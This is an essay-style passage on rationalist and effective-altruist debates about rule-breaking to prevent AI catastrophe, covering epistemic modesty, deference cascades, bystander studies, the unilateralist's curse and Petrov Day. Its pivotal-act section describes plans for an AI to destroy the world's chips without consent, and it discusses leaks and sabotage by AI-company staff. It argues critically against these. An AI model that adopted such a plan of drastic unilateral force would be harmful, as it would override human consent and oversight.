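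The argument that violence is useless does not extend to fraud, because stolen money pays for as much lobbying as honestly raised money until someone discovers the theft. That argument alone therefore gives readers no reason to be honest with donors.

One reader reported that people had drawn the natural conclusion and asked whether terrorism would be worth it if it worked. Yudkowsky denied having said it would be and linked to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He thus seems to regard the futility of violence as an additional argument, meant for people who aren't persuaded by the older one in that essay.

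The reader who reported this wasn't satisfied, and suggested a different reason for keeping the rules, which is that people need to be able to trust one another even at the end of the world, and perhaps then most of all. The reader wasn't confident of this, but it fits Yudkowsky's own account of the problem very well. If survival requires the United States and China to sign a treaty and believe each other's promises, then the people who want the treaty must not be known for lying or throwing firebombs. Higher stakes make it more important that others can trust them. This argument would fail only for an act that solved the whole problem by itself, so that nobody needed to cooperate afterwards.

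### Airstrikes and private force

The treaty Yudkowsky wants would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country defied it and diplomacy failed, other countries would destroy its data centre with conventional weapons. He would accept this even against North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Critics ask how he can support governments bombing data centres and still condemn a man with a petrol bomb.

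Yudkowsky answers that lawful force is predictable and avoidable. A taxpayer knows who might punish her and what she must do to prevent it. A government that has heard the treaty's terms can avoid an airstrike by not building the data centre, and if everyone understands the terms, perhaps nobody will have to launch one. Targets of private attackers can't learn any such terms, because anyone may decide to become the next attacker.

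That difference is real and answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it may not always favour the state. A Russian commenter described laws so broad that everybody breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they like. Another pointed to the English Civil War, in which Parliament took up arms against a king who was breaking the country's established rules. A third asked what people should do if AI companies bought enough influence to prevent any law at all.

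Someone replied to the third that private fighters would then have to defeat the American and Chinese militaries, which would be much harder than winning a vote. That is another argument from futility, and a good one. The difference between law and private force doesn't by itself show that people must do nothing when governments refuse to act.

Presidents also run on corrupted hardware. A leader who orders an airstrike could be as self-deceived as any bomber, and could do far more damage. Governments can at least reduce the risk by publishing their conditions in advance and requiring several people to agree that someone has broken them. Under a treaty that works this way, whoever is most alarmed can't decide alone.

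Suppose the stakes are as high as Yudkowsky thinks. The argument from bias still holds as long as mistakes endanger the same thing the rule-breaker hopes to save. The argument from trust gets stronger whenever the solution needs other people's cooperation. The argument from futility applies to the attacks people contemplate, but it can't rule out an effective act that nobody has thought of yet. Anyone who keeps fixed rules has to accept that in some very rare case she would keep them and everyone would die. Her defence is that she could not have told that case apart from the far more common ones in which breaking the rules would have been a mistake.

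### Pivotal acts

For years Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought that somebody would have to carry out a "pivotal act", a single action by one group that would prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example was an AI that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI systems. He meant it to show how powerful the AI would have to be, not as a plan. According to a comment under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Nate Soares thought that people would probably kill themselves by accident within a few years of having human-level AI "if no pivotal act occurs".

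This would be an extremely drastic act, in which a small group used overwhelming power to destroy other people's property around the world, without their consent, because it was sure that this was for everyone's good. Yudkowsky had described in 2008 how people come to hold such beliefs. His argument from futility doesn't apply here either, since a pivotal act by definition works.

In 2008 he declined to call his rules absolute, and he said that a well-designed AI wouldn't share the human weakness for power. But people would have to build this AI, decide that it was trustworthy and choose when to use it, and they would face all the same temptations. One early commenter on the 2008 essay asked how AIs programmed by corrupted humans could be free of corruption.

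Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, criticised the whole approach in 2022. He objected more to the intention to perform the act than to the act itself. A laboratory that plans to shut down all its rivals by force gives them reason to race it and governments reason to fear it. Its staff may also struggle to trust colleagues who are willing to do this. Critch thought that a laboratory with alarming results should show them to outsiders who could regulate the industry, and that people who considered this hopeless had given up too easily.

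His criticism applies the argument from trust years before the act takes place. Someone who will need nobody's cooperation once her AI is running still needs a great deal of it while she builds the AI. Hiding her intention would mean deceiving her staff, investors and government for years, which breaks another of the rules.

Whether Critch was right depends on whether outsiders can be convinced in time. Soares didn't expect most people to see the need for the hardest technical work until it was too late. If governments are equally slow, everyone may die while a group waits for them to act. The group's members will feel a strong pull towards acting alone, and may have good arguments for it. A group that had merely misjudged its own AI would feel the same pull and might have the same arguments, and it could do more harm than any fraudster.

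MIRI has since moved towards the approach that fits the 2008 essays better. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) says the organisation's objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. This aim is as large as a pivotal act, but MIRI can achieve it only by persuading governments, which remain free to refuse. MIRI says nothing less will be enough, so if governments refuse, its staff will expect to die even though they kept to their rules.

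## How far to trust your own judgement against the group's

A researcher who thinks her company is about to release a dangerous AI model has to estimate how likely she is to be right when well-informed colleagues disagree. Rationalists and effective altruists have argued for years about how much a person's own opinion should count in such cases. Two of the main statements, one on each side, appeared on the EA Forum within a day of each other in October 2017.

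### One reading among many

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that on almost every question, people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of an equally well-informed person.

In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about one tree. Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable, so his best estimate is 60%. If they argued over 10,000 trees, Oliver would do better by splitting the difference each time than by always siding with Adam. Adam can't understand why the shape of the leaves doesn't convince Beatrice, but she is just as puzzled that it convinces him. Since he also knows that they are equally reliable, he should say 60% too.

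Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already takes the leaves into account. If Adam starts from 60% and then moves up because of the leaves, he counts them twice. Staying at 60% may seem odd when Adam has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't, but it doesn't ignore them.

Averaging works better with more people because their errors partly cancel. The average of ten independent guesses typically has about a third of one person's error, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth. When the others are experts and you aren't, adopting their view is better than averaging it with your own.

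Lewis's rule is to find the people who know most about the question, believe them if they agree, and not be confident of any answer if they don't. For example, a poll of 38 American economists found them fairly evenly divided on whether minimum wages destroy jobs, though all of them know the introductory-course argument that they do. By this rule, a student who has taken only that course shouldn't be confident in the argument, however decisive it may seem to her. If she has evidence the economists haven't seen, she should publish it and see whether they change their minds.

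Averaging estimates can go wrong when people have seen different evidence. In an example Lewis takes from the programmer Hal Finney, you see one of two coins land heads, and a friend sees the other land heads. Each of you says there is a 50% chance that both are heads. The average is still 50%, but you can now both be certain, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%. Something similar could easily happen in a safety team, though Lewis treats the problem as a technicality. Suppose two testers both start out thinking there is a 10% chance a model is dangerous, and each moves to 30% after running a different, independent test. The average is 30%, but anyone who combines the two results should think the chance is about 62%. People need to ask one another what they know before they average their estimates.

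Lewis also admits that few epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, accept a view as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and become less modest. He avoids this by not applying the rule of deferring to modesty itself, an exemption he concedes is inelegant.

Choosing which experts to trust causes more trouble in practice. In the early 1940s, most specialists in explosives would probably have said that nobody could build a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. The physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. To know which group to believe, you had to see that the question was about physics, which takes some understanding of the subject. Lewis suggests looking for a third party who has heard both groups, such as the governments that decided to pay for the research.

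### When nobody gains by being right

Yudkowsky's *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, starts from experts' incentives. If you think you see a $20 bill that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours, you should doubt your eyes, because one of the thousands of people passing by would have picked it up. Similarly, anyone who spots a large mistake in a share price can get rich by correcting it, so Yudkowsky doesn't expect to spot any himself.

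Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. The bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy did well, and outsiders who saw the mistake could neither correct it nor profit from it. A serious error could therefore last for years, even at an institution full of professional economists. Yudkowsky sorts such failures into three kinds. In the first, the people who decide aren't the ones who benefit. In the second, the people who know something can't get it across to those who need it. The third is a bad equilibrium, where everyone would be better off if they all changed course but nobody gains by changing alone.

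The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, points out that in such cases many insiders may already agree with the critic but be unable to act. This makes the critic's claim much easier to believe, since it doesn't require everyone at the bank to be a fool.

Lewis accepts that institutions have bad incentives but asks critics, "How are you better?" A drug company may care only about sales, but drugs that work are easier to sell, so its research should do better than chance. An amateur who spots a bias in the experts may share it, and usually knows less than they do. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* (2017) similarly says that people who claim to detect institutional failures should have decent evidence that they are above average.

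Yudkowsky answered that, in the Japanese case, he hadn't worked out monetary policy for himself. He had read economists, such as the blogger Scott Sumner, whose reasoning seemed sound and whose earlier predictions he had seen come true. He later found that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank too. So he was choosing between experts, which modest people also have to do. Lewis does it when he discounts philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God, because believers are more likely to enter the field. The two men differ more over how confident to be afterwards. Yudkowsky was sure about Japan, whereas Lewis's rule would have left him unsure because the experts disagreed.

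### Japan and the light bulbs

In 2013 the Bank of Japan got a new governor and began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky wrote that the economy, which had been shrinking, immediately grew by 2.3%, and he took this as confirmation.

Matthew Barnett checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023). Japan's output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and Barnett saw no significant change in the trend afterwards. Inflation also stayed below the Bank of Japan's 2% target for most of the following decade. Barnett doesn't say the bank was wrong to create more money, and growth might have been slower if it hadn't. But Yudkowsky had offered Japan as a rare case in which a government tested his advice, and he misread the result.

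Even a clear success would have been weak evidence of Yudkowsky's judgement in general because, as he says, governments will only try his most mainstream suggestions. A commenter gave the example of someone who proposes 50 policies, of which the government adopts ten and eight work well. That record looks excellent, but any expert might have seen at once that 30 of the other 40 proposals were terrible.

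Yudkowsky's second case is his partner's winter depression, which he had mentioned to Dixon-Luinenburg. Ordinary lightboxes hadn't helped her but the sun in Chile had, so he tried much more light, though he couldn't find a published study of the idea. He eventually hung 130 bulbs in their home for about $600, and her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter. They partly returned in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

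The evidence is one patient with no comparison group, and he says he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for others. But he didn't need to be confident, because the bulbs were affordable and he could switch them off. *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter, suggests his analysis will mostly help people who would never have tried the bulbs because they assume some diligent researcher already had. One commenter thought he probably wasn't the first person to try brighter lights, but wasn't surprised that his doctor hadn't heard of the idea, since nobody can patent buying more bulbs. The commenter would be very surprised, though, if anyone cured cancer with things from a drugstore.

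Neither side has counted how often people who reject expert opinion turn out to be right. Yudkowsky calls the Japanese example cherry-picked. Lewis thinks even the most admired contrarians are right less than half the time, though more often than chance. He gives no names or figures. If he is right, it would make sense to investigate their ideas without believing most of them.

### Asking for a hero licence

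*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) complains about people who demand credentials before they will let anyone attempt something difficult. The dialogue is set in 2010, when Yudkowsky was starting *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. A masked stranger from the future tells him that the book will, among other things, become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its website. Yudkowsky puts the chance of a success that large at about 10%. Pat Modesto, who knows fan fiction well, thinks 0.1% would be generous.

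Pat assumes that 90% of the stories are bad and that 90% of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. If Yudkowsky can get into the top tenth of those, Pat puts his chance of being the best at 1 in 500, then lowers it to 1 in 1,000 to account for competition from other websites. Pat also learns that Yudkowsky has never written any Harry Potter fiction, consulted any of the leading authors or read all the original books. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license".

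He objects that the demand would turn away the eventual winner along with everyone else. He also objects to a second calculation, in which Pat gives him an 80% chance of staying enthusiastic, 50% of writing fast enough, 25% of getting the story in his head onto the page and 50% of learning quickly from his mistakes. These multiply to 5%, but an enthusiastic writer is more likely to write fast, and a writer who falls behind can catch up. Listing enough things that have to go right and multiplying their chances can make any project look hopeless.

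Yudkowsky suspects that the real objection is about status. He thinks most people feel indignant when someone unimportant attempts something important, and then look for reasons to believe that others are already handling it. Another character, Maude, insists that AI alignment, the problem of making very capable AI do what people want, can't be both important and neglected. She first says that plenty of academics are already working on it. When that argument fails, she supposes that research funders must have studied the problem carefully and decided against funding it, although nobody has seen their analysis.

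Yudkowsky wrote both sides of this argument, mostly in 2014, when he knew how well his Harry Potter fan novel had done. Its success shows that Pat's method can fail badly, but not how many equally hopeful people wrote stories that nobody read. Pat may have a good record as a forecaster but is less helpful as an adviser, because a failed fan story takes up some of its author's evenings and hurts nobody else. Yudkowsky could reasonably have written the novel even at Pat's odds.

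Leaking dangerous information is different, because the leaker can't undo it if it goes badly. It makes sense to ask for more evidence of someone's judgement when her mistakes will harm other people.

Some people also trust their own judgement too readily. In what psychologists call "moral self-licensing", people who have done something good may then feel free to behave worse. The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo (2021), in *I'm, like, a very smart person*, proposes an intellectual version to explain why people pronounce on subjects outside their expertise or refuse to guard against bias. He wasn't writing about rationalists, but someone who has spent years studying bias might well feel that she has already dealt with her own.

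It is also unclear how many people hold the view that Yudkowsky attacks. One reader who commented on another chapter of the book, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, agreed with his point about incentives but found it fairly obvious, and had never encountered the extreme modesty he described.

### Do effective altruists defer too much?

Lewis thought members of both communities were too confident when they disagreed with outside experts and too obedient towards a few admired insiders.

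Joey Savoie co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. In its *Deference Culture in EA* (2022), he agreed that the movement defers a lot and thought the right amount depends on what a person knows and how much time she has. A driver who has never looked under the bonnet should trust the mechanic, but someone who has spent thousands of hours on engines may know more than the mechanic about a rare part.

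Savoie describes John, who has read one book on effective altruism and gives 10% of his income to charities that GiveWell recommends, which Savoie thinks is the ideal choice for him. Sally has worked in the movement for years, knows of good projects that most people have missed, and has spent dozens of hours investigating some of them. She still gives her money to the movement's standard funds because their managers have more experience. Savoie considers this a loss, since Sally could have been one of those managers if she had happened to take a different job. He also thinks expertise counts for less when a question depends on values. GiveWell knows much more than its donors about malaria, but it is far less sure how to weigh a higher income against a life saved.

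Some readers doubted that effective altruists defer more than other people. One had known graduate students and law students, and suspected that effective altruists just admit to deferring more often. In this reader's view, a law student would say "I think X" where an effective altruist would admit to believing X because a colleague does. Another reader replied that effective altruists still defer a lot for a movement that tells people to think for themselves. A third thought most members should defer more, because people naturally overrate their own opinions.

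Someone arguing for less deference replied that experienced people had advised against starting several organisations that went on to do extremely valuable work. Their examples were FTX, which collapsed five months after this reply, and Charity Entrepreneurship.

One participant worried that the whole discussion was anecdotal. Nobody cited a survey, and there doesn't seem to be one that compares how much effective altruists and other people defer. Such a survey would be hard to design, because researchers would need to know what each person thought before hearing anyone else's opinion.

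Later writers have mostly argued about which people deserve trust. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* considered how much weight to give Yudkowsky's forecasts, but its writer later decided that a second version should either drop the overall claim about how far to defer to him or defend it more explicitly. In *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, a blogger describes growing more impressed by the movement's leaders after getting to know them and joining Forethought, a research organisation. He may be right, but some of the people he is judging are now his colleagues.

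### When nine people copy the first

Deference can destroy the independence that makes a group's judgement worth trusting. In the earlier voting example, each of the ten judges errs 10% of the time, but the majority is almost never wrong when they decide independently. If nine of them copy the first, the group is wrong 10% of the time, and an outsider still sees ten people who agree.

This can happen even if none of the judges is lazy. Suppose they speak in turn and each hears everyone before her. The first two call a project safe. The third thinks it is dangerous, but she knows that two judges are more likely to be right than one, so she calls it safe too. This is sensible, since following the majority of the three cuts her chance of error from 10% to about 3%. But she would have said "safe" whatever she thought, so the fourth judge learns nothing from her and reasons the same way, as does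 everyone after that.

| How the ten judges decide | Chance that most are wrong |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 0.015% |
| Each weighs the earlier verdicts with her own | 1.2% |
| Nine copy the first | 10% |

The middle row assumes that a torn judge goes with her own opinion, and that safe and dangerous projects are equally common. Under these assumptions, the group errs about 80 times as often as it would with a secret ballot, even though every member reasons well.

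Partial deference causes a milder version of the same problem. A commenter under Lewis's essay described an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each mixing their own estimate with the average so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight, because early guesses counted too much. If ten people each count the running average and their own estimate equally, the first guess makes up 35% of the final average, when it should make up 10%.

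People may also hide how much they are copying others, even from themselves. *The problem of graceful deference* gives an example from 2016, when its author explained why decision theory was useful for understanding AI. The author now wishes the answer had been "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that". Anyone who heard the original explanation would have counted it as an independent opinion. Several people may each give persuasive reasons for a choice they all made because of one man, and if he is wrong, they all will be.

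### Keeping two estimates

Lewis proposes that people keep two estimates and say which one they are giving. The first is based only on the evidence and arguments, and the second also takes other people's views into account. In conversation, rationalists often call the first an "impression" and the second a "belief". A commenter under Lewis's essay traced this usage to a 2008 post by Hal Finney, which the researcher Katja Grace revived in 2017.

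In the oak tree example, sharing impressions rather than final beliefs prevents double counting. Beatrice's own impression is 40%, but she moves to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and she tells Charlie 60%. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, averages the three numbers he has, 80%, 60% and 40%, and gets 60%. Beatrice's 60% is already the average of her impression and Adam's, so Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times. If Beatrice had told him her impression, he would have got 53%. Lewis thinks people should usually report their impressions and keep their final beliefs mostly for their own decisions.

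This also answers the complaint that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover that the experts were wrong. A scientist can think that her theory is probably mistaken and still spend years on it, because a field does better when some people explore unlikely ideas. Lewis quotes Scott Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan. Sumner argues for his own theories regardless of what other economists believe, but says that if he were dictator he would adopt the policy most of them favour. One participant in the debate over Savoie's post similarly says that people looking for new ideas should avoid thinking like everyone else, while those who hand out money should defer whenever someone else is better informed.

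Sumner's arrangement resembles the advice to "comply in action, defy in thought", and it leaves room for heroic responsibility. Suppose the researcher at the AI company has the impression that the model is 80% likely to help people make biological weapons, but after hearing the safety team she believes the chance is 30%. A 30% chance is still alarming, and it gives her good reason to keep pressing for another test or an outside review, but it is a much weaker reason to send the file to a newspaper.

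She also has to allow for colleagues who are only repeating the safety team's view. It would have helped if everyone had written down their own impression before the team reported. Even those impressions wouldn't be fully independent, since people can't easily work out what they would think if they had never heard of Yudkowsky.

People may also find it hard to keep two estimates. Lewis concedes that many people couldn't spend their lives on an idea they expected to fail, and that those who make great discoveries may need to be overconfident. He proposes that other people check their conclusions before anyone relies on them. That works for a theory about interest rates, because there is time to check it. But someone overconfident enough to do original work on dangerous technology may also be able to act on that work before anyone has checked it.

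## Whether inaction or rash action has done more harm

Effective altruists commenting on kuhanj's talk, which asked them to feel more heroic responsibility, argued about whether overconfidence or excessive deference has done more harm. Overconfident people may act before anyone can check their work, and people who defer too readily may let a disaster happen that they could have prevented.

His main critic was Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. Shah wrote in an EA Forum comment that the norm's track record seems quite bad, even excluding FTX. He argued that if 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they finish it. If each tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01%, 99% of it remains, and he expected many of them to make things worse. He thought people who feel responsible for everything leave useful jobs because those jobs won't fix everything,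 cut corners that matter, and undervalue management and maintenance. He thought they also talk themselves into long shots by saying that even a 1% chance would be worth it, when the real chance is 0.0001%.

kuhanj replied that people who take too little responsibility have done far more harm. His examples included factory farming, climate change and billionaires who could reduce poverty and don't. He thought people overlook this harm because nobody visibly makes a mistake. He had never met anyone who left a useful job because it wouldn't solve everything, but he saw plenty of apathy and laziness.

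Shah and kuhanj disagreed less than it first seemed. Shah agreed that the world would be better if most people thought more like effective altruists, and said he was only talking about what to tell effective altruists. kuhanj doubted that most effective altruists put much weight on doing good when choosing jobs or donations, but granted that the norm can go wrong for those who do.

That concession matters because omissions account for more harm in any total almost by definition. Every preventable death counts as one, and this includes most of the world's misery. *Three intuitions about effective altruism* (2022) similarly describes an omission in the pandemic. It recalls a hope, held before covid, that serious people would come forward in a global crisis and make sure it went well. None did, and even New Zealand, which handled covid very well, focused on its own citizens. That may be a fair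 complaint about governments, but it doesn't show whether a committed person will do more good by pushing harder.

Harm from action is easier to see but can be just as hard to add up. In another discussion, an effective altruist called calebp claimed that almost all the movement's projects have little potential for harm. Shah named FTX as an exception. He also found it plausible that a lot of political action, and of movement-building for its own sake, had done serious harm on balance. Setting aside his worries about acting unilaterally, he wasn't sure whether he would shut it all down if he could. calebp conceded that there were exceptions but didn't think any of Shah's examples except FTX was very dangerous. Both men know the movement well, but they disagreed about whether some of its main activities had helped.

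### A seizure over the intercom

Psychologists have directly measured one kind of inaction, diffusion of responsibility, which is the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act. In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched a man murder Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had called the police. Later researchers questioned that story, but it had already prompted a famous experiment on diffusion of responsibility.

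In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms and told them they would discuss college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter said he wouldn't be listening. The other voices each student heard were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and tell someone.

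The main comparison involved 52 women, who differed in how many other people they thought could hear.

| Other listeners she believed in | Reported before the seizure ended | Average time | Chance that someone helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is calculated with the formula used earlier for the chance that somebody launches a bad project. A victim with five listeners is no more likely to get help than a victim with one, because each of the five is much less likely to act. Help also comes more slowly. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having received help, while a victim with five had no chance.

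The students who stayed put weren't indifferent, as many had trembling hands and, when the experimenter came in, asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Students who knew that others were listening also said this had made no difference to them, although the figures show that it had. This helps the case for Harry's speech. If people can't tell that they are leaving a problem to others, a rule to act as though nobody else will might correct the mistake. Darley and Latané didn't test such a rule, and the 31% is only four of the 13 women in the largest group.

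### Street fights on camera

Outside the laboratory, a bystander usually helps. In *Would I be helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. They counted any attempt by a bystander to calm things down as an intervention, such as making a soothing gesture, blocking a blow, pulling someone away or comforting a victim.

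At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. The rate didn't differ detectably between the three countries, though people in central Cape Town feel much less safe. Each extra bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. Earlier studies that used other methods found much less help. One based on official case files from the 1980s found a rate of 10.8%, and observers in bars saw somebody calm a fight between 26% and 40% of the time. Philpot and colleagues think such methods miss a lot in a chaotic scene.

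Their own figure may be somewhat high, because they counted small gestures and filmed districts full of bars, where drink may have made people bolder. But the footage had no sound, so they missed everyone who only shouted.

The street footage is consistent with the intercom experiment. On average, 16 bystanders watched each conflict and fewer than four intervened, so most people still did nothing. This doesn't matter much on a street with enough bystanders, who can also see one another, whereas the students couldn't tell whether anyone had already gone for help. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research using such footage, reports that people who step in seldom get hurt. It concludes that getting bystanders to intervene isn't the main problem in serious emergencies.

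AI risk resembles the intercom case more than the street case in this respect, because staff at different companies often can't see what others know or whether anyone has raised an alarm. A badly handled warning is also less visible than a person bleeding on the pavement in front of sixteen people.

### From helping a stranger to a drastic act

These studies measure whether people do something that is almost certainly good. Walking down a corridor to report a seizure takes a minute, and an unnecessary report does no damage. The researcher who might leak her company's test results doesn't know whether a leak would help or harm. Diffusion of responsibility would make her less likely to leak them whether or not it's a good idea, so it could prevent harm as well as good.

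Freitas-Groff (2017) builds on this in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, arguing that people may conform too much when thinking alone, but that their instinct to hold back may be about right when any one of them could act for everybody. If so, someone who also deliberately follows the principle of conformity will correct for the same problem twice.

The ten judges from the earlier example show how this could work. They launch 65% of harmful projects when each acts on her own opinion. If a judge who favours a project instead acts only 31% of the time, the rate at which women in the largest intercom group reported the seizure, the judges launch 27% of the harmful projects and miss only 4% of the good ones. That is close to the best they could do without talking to each other.

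The match is a coincidence, since nobody has measured how often people act when they privately favour a leak or a risky experiment. But it shows that the hesitation Harry wants to abolish can be useful. That hesitation may still be too weak, since people in Joshua Lewis and colleagues' experiments usually acted too often despite their reluctance.

Authority also changes what bystanders do. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* examines footage of the 2020 killing by police officers. About a minute and a half after Derek Chauvin put his knee on Floyd's neck, a passer-by, Darnella Frazier, began filming. Others filmed too, called out to the officers and moved closer. None of them pulled Chauvin away, and Floyd died. Frazier's video later helped a jury convict Chauvin. The bystanders did a good deal without using force, but this didn't save Floyd, and a stronger sense of responsibility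 might only have got someone else hurt. Staff who object to what their own company is doing are in a similar position, because the people they would normally report a problem to are the ones they want to stop.

### Counting heroes

Bostrom and colleagues admit they can't say the world would have turned out better if everyone in the past had followed their principle of conformity. They point out that mavericks and dissidents started much of what people now call progress, often against the wishes of nearly everyone around them.

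Bostrom and colleagues use the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Many other people had clearance to read it, and Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of them thought a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have lost it and kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that he could have included outsiders in the imaginary vote, many of whom would have wanted to see the documents. That defends the principle in this case, but it also lets a would-be leaker keep adding voters until a majority favors the leak.

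David Hornbein stressed the admission in his 2020 post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. He noted that an earlier version of the paper said the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the sun, a passage the published version dropped. His examples of people who did great good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler, who saved more than a thousand Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who repeatedly returned to the American South to lead enslaved people to freedom. He argued that dissenters already face lawsuits, prison and lost promotions, and that a general rule in favour of conformity would discourage them further.

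Most of these cases don't fit the curse, though, because the people involved had different aims. A commenter under Hornbein's post pointed out that Galileo and the Church did not share the same values, and that many of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers exposed. Tubman and the slaveholders also had different aims, not just different estimates of the common good. Her story is a good reason to defy people who are doing something terrible, but it is much weaker evidence on whether one member of a well-meaning research team should overrule the other nine.

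A list of heroes is also a biased sample. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people defy everyone around them, of whom 50 do great good and 950 do some harm. If historians remember 80% of the successes and 2% of the failures, their books will contain 40 successes and 19 failures, and a reader will conclude that defiance works about two times in three. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of this bias themselves. The size of the effects matters too. If each success did 20 times as much good as each failure did harm, the 1,000 people would still have left the world slightly better off.

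Lists of disasters have the same flaw. The EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* entry mentions the rabbits that Thomas Austin brought to Australia, which people remember because they did so much damage. Few people have heard of the many imported animals that died within a month, and nobody lists the good ideas that people dropped in deference to their colleagues.

Bostrom and colleagues think their argument could survive even if acting alone has done more good than harm. Scholars in earlier centuries may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse pushed them towards the right amount of independence. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so the old deference may be gone, leaving nothing to offset the curse. Bostrom and colleagues offer this as a possibility and don't try to measure either bias.

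Several of Hornbein's readers thought that technology had made the historical record a poor guide. One wrote that if the inventor of the machine gun had stayed in bed, someone else would have built one slightly later, whereas an invention might now end human history. Others answered that people in every age could have said the same. Still, it seems that few people in the past could have done irreversible harm to the whole world, so we can't learn much from past mavericks about the few who now might. Because humanity is still here, history also contains no case in which either rash action or inaction killed everyone.

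Another commenter also recommended thinking independently and acting together. That advice would have suited Galileo, who only needed to think and publish, but it fits Tubman's case poorly because she could hardly have sought a group's approval for her journeys.

### Petrov and Arkhipov

Two Soviet officers who may have prevented a nuclear war appear on both sides of this argument.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov later said he had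 been no more than about 50% sure.

On 27 October 1962, during the missile crisis, American ships near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. According to Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, the captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, was also aboard and talked the captain into surfacing instead. Other submariners remembered the scene differently, so Arkhipov's exact part is uncertain.

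Under kuhanj's talk, one commenter offered Petrov as a model for people who want to be heroes without being reckless. But kuhanj disagreed with that description and thought what both officers did looked like heroic responsibility. They had to decide quickly, without knowing the truth, and the people around them disagreed. Either could easily have told himself that his job was to follow orders and go along with the group.

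Both descriptions are accurate, because the two men trusted their own judgement over the group's, as Harry would want, and used it to stop something drastic, as an advocate of caution would want. Hornbein lists Petrov as someone who did good by acting alone, but Petrov's action was only to decline to sound an alarm.

Neither man fits a simple rule of deference. If Petrov had given his own judgment no more weight than the instrument readings, he would have reported an attack. Under the principle of conformity, too, a lone objector should sometimes stand aside. But the possible harms in these cases were so unequal that one objector should have been enough. Wrongly dismissing a real attack might have lost Petrov's country some minutes in which to retaliate, while wrongly reporting one might have led his superiors to start a war. With odds near 50%, it was sensible to risk the less damaging mistake.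 A rule requiring everyone to agree would be a terrible way to run a charity, but its bias toward inaction is right when the proposed act is a nuclear launch.

The two stories therefore support a narrower lesson than either side usually draws, namely that a person should be more willing to defy the group to prevent an irreversible act than to carry one out. They don't help someone who believes, as many people worried about AI do, that the group's ordinary work is the irreversible act. If she sabotages that work, she may see herself as Petrov while her colleagues may see her as the officer who wanted to fire the torpedo.

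### The button on LessWrong

LessWrong celebrates 26 September as Petrov Day. For the 2019 anniversary, its staff ran an experiment in which they gave 125 users codes that could each take down the site's front page for the day, and none of the users entered theirs.

In 2020 they gave codes to 270 users. One of them, Chris Leong, received a private message from an account whose name looked like an administrator's. It said that he was in a smaller group chosen for a second stage, and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within 30 minutes. He entered his, and the front page disappeared. He said afterwards that he had thought it was a game. Some users were upset because they saw the day as a serious test of whether community members could trust one another. Others thought that a button on a website was obviously a game, and that nobody had told the players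 how seriously to take it.

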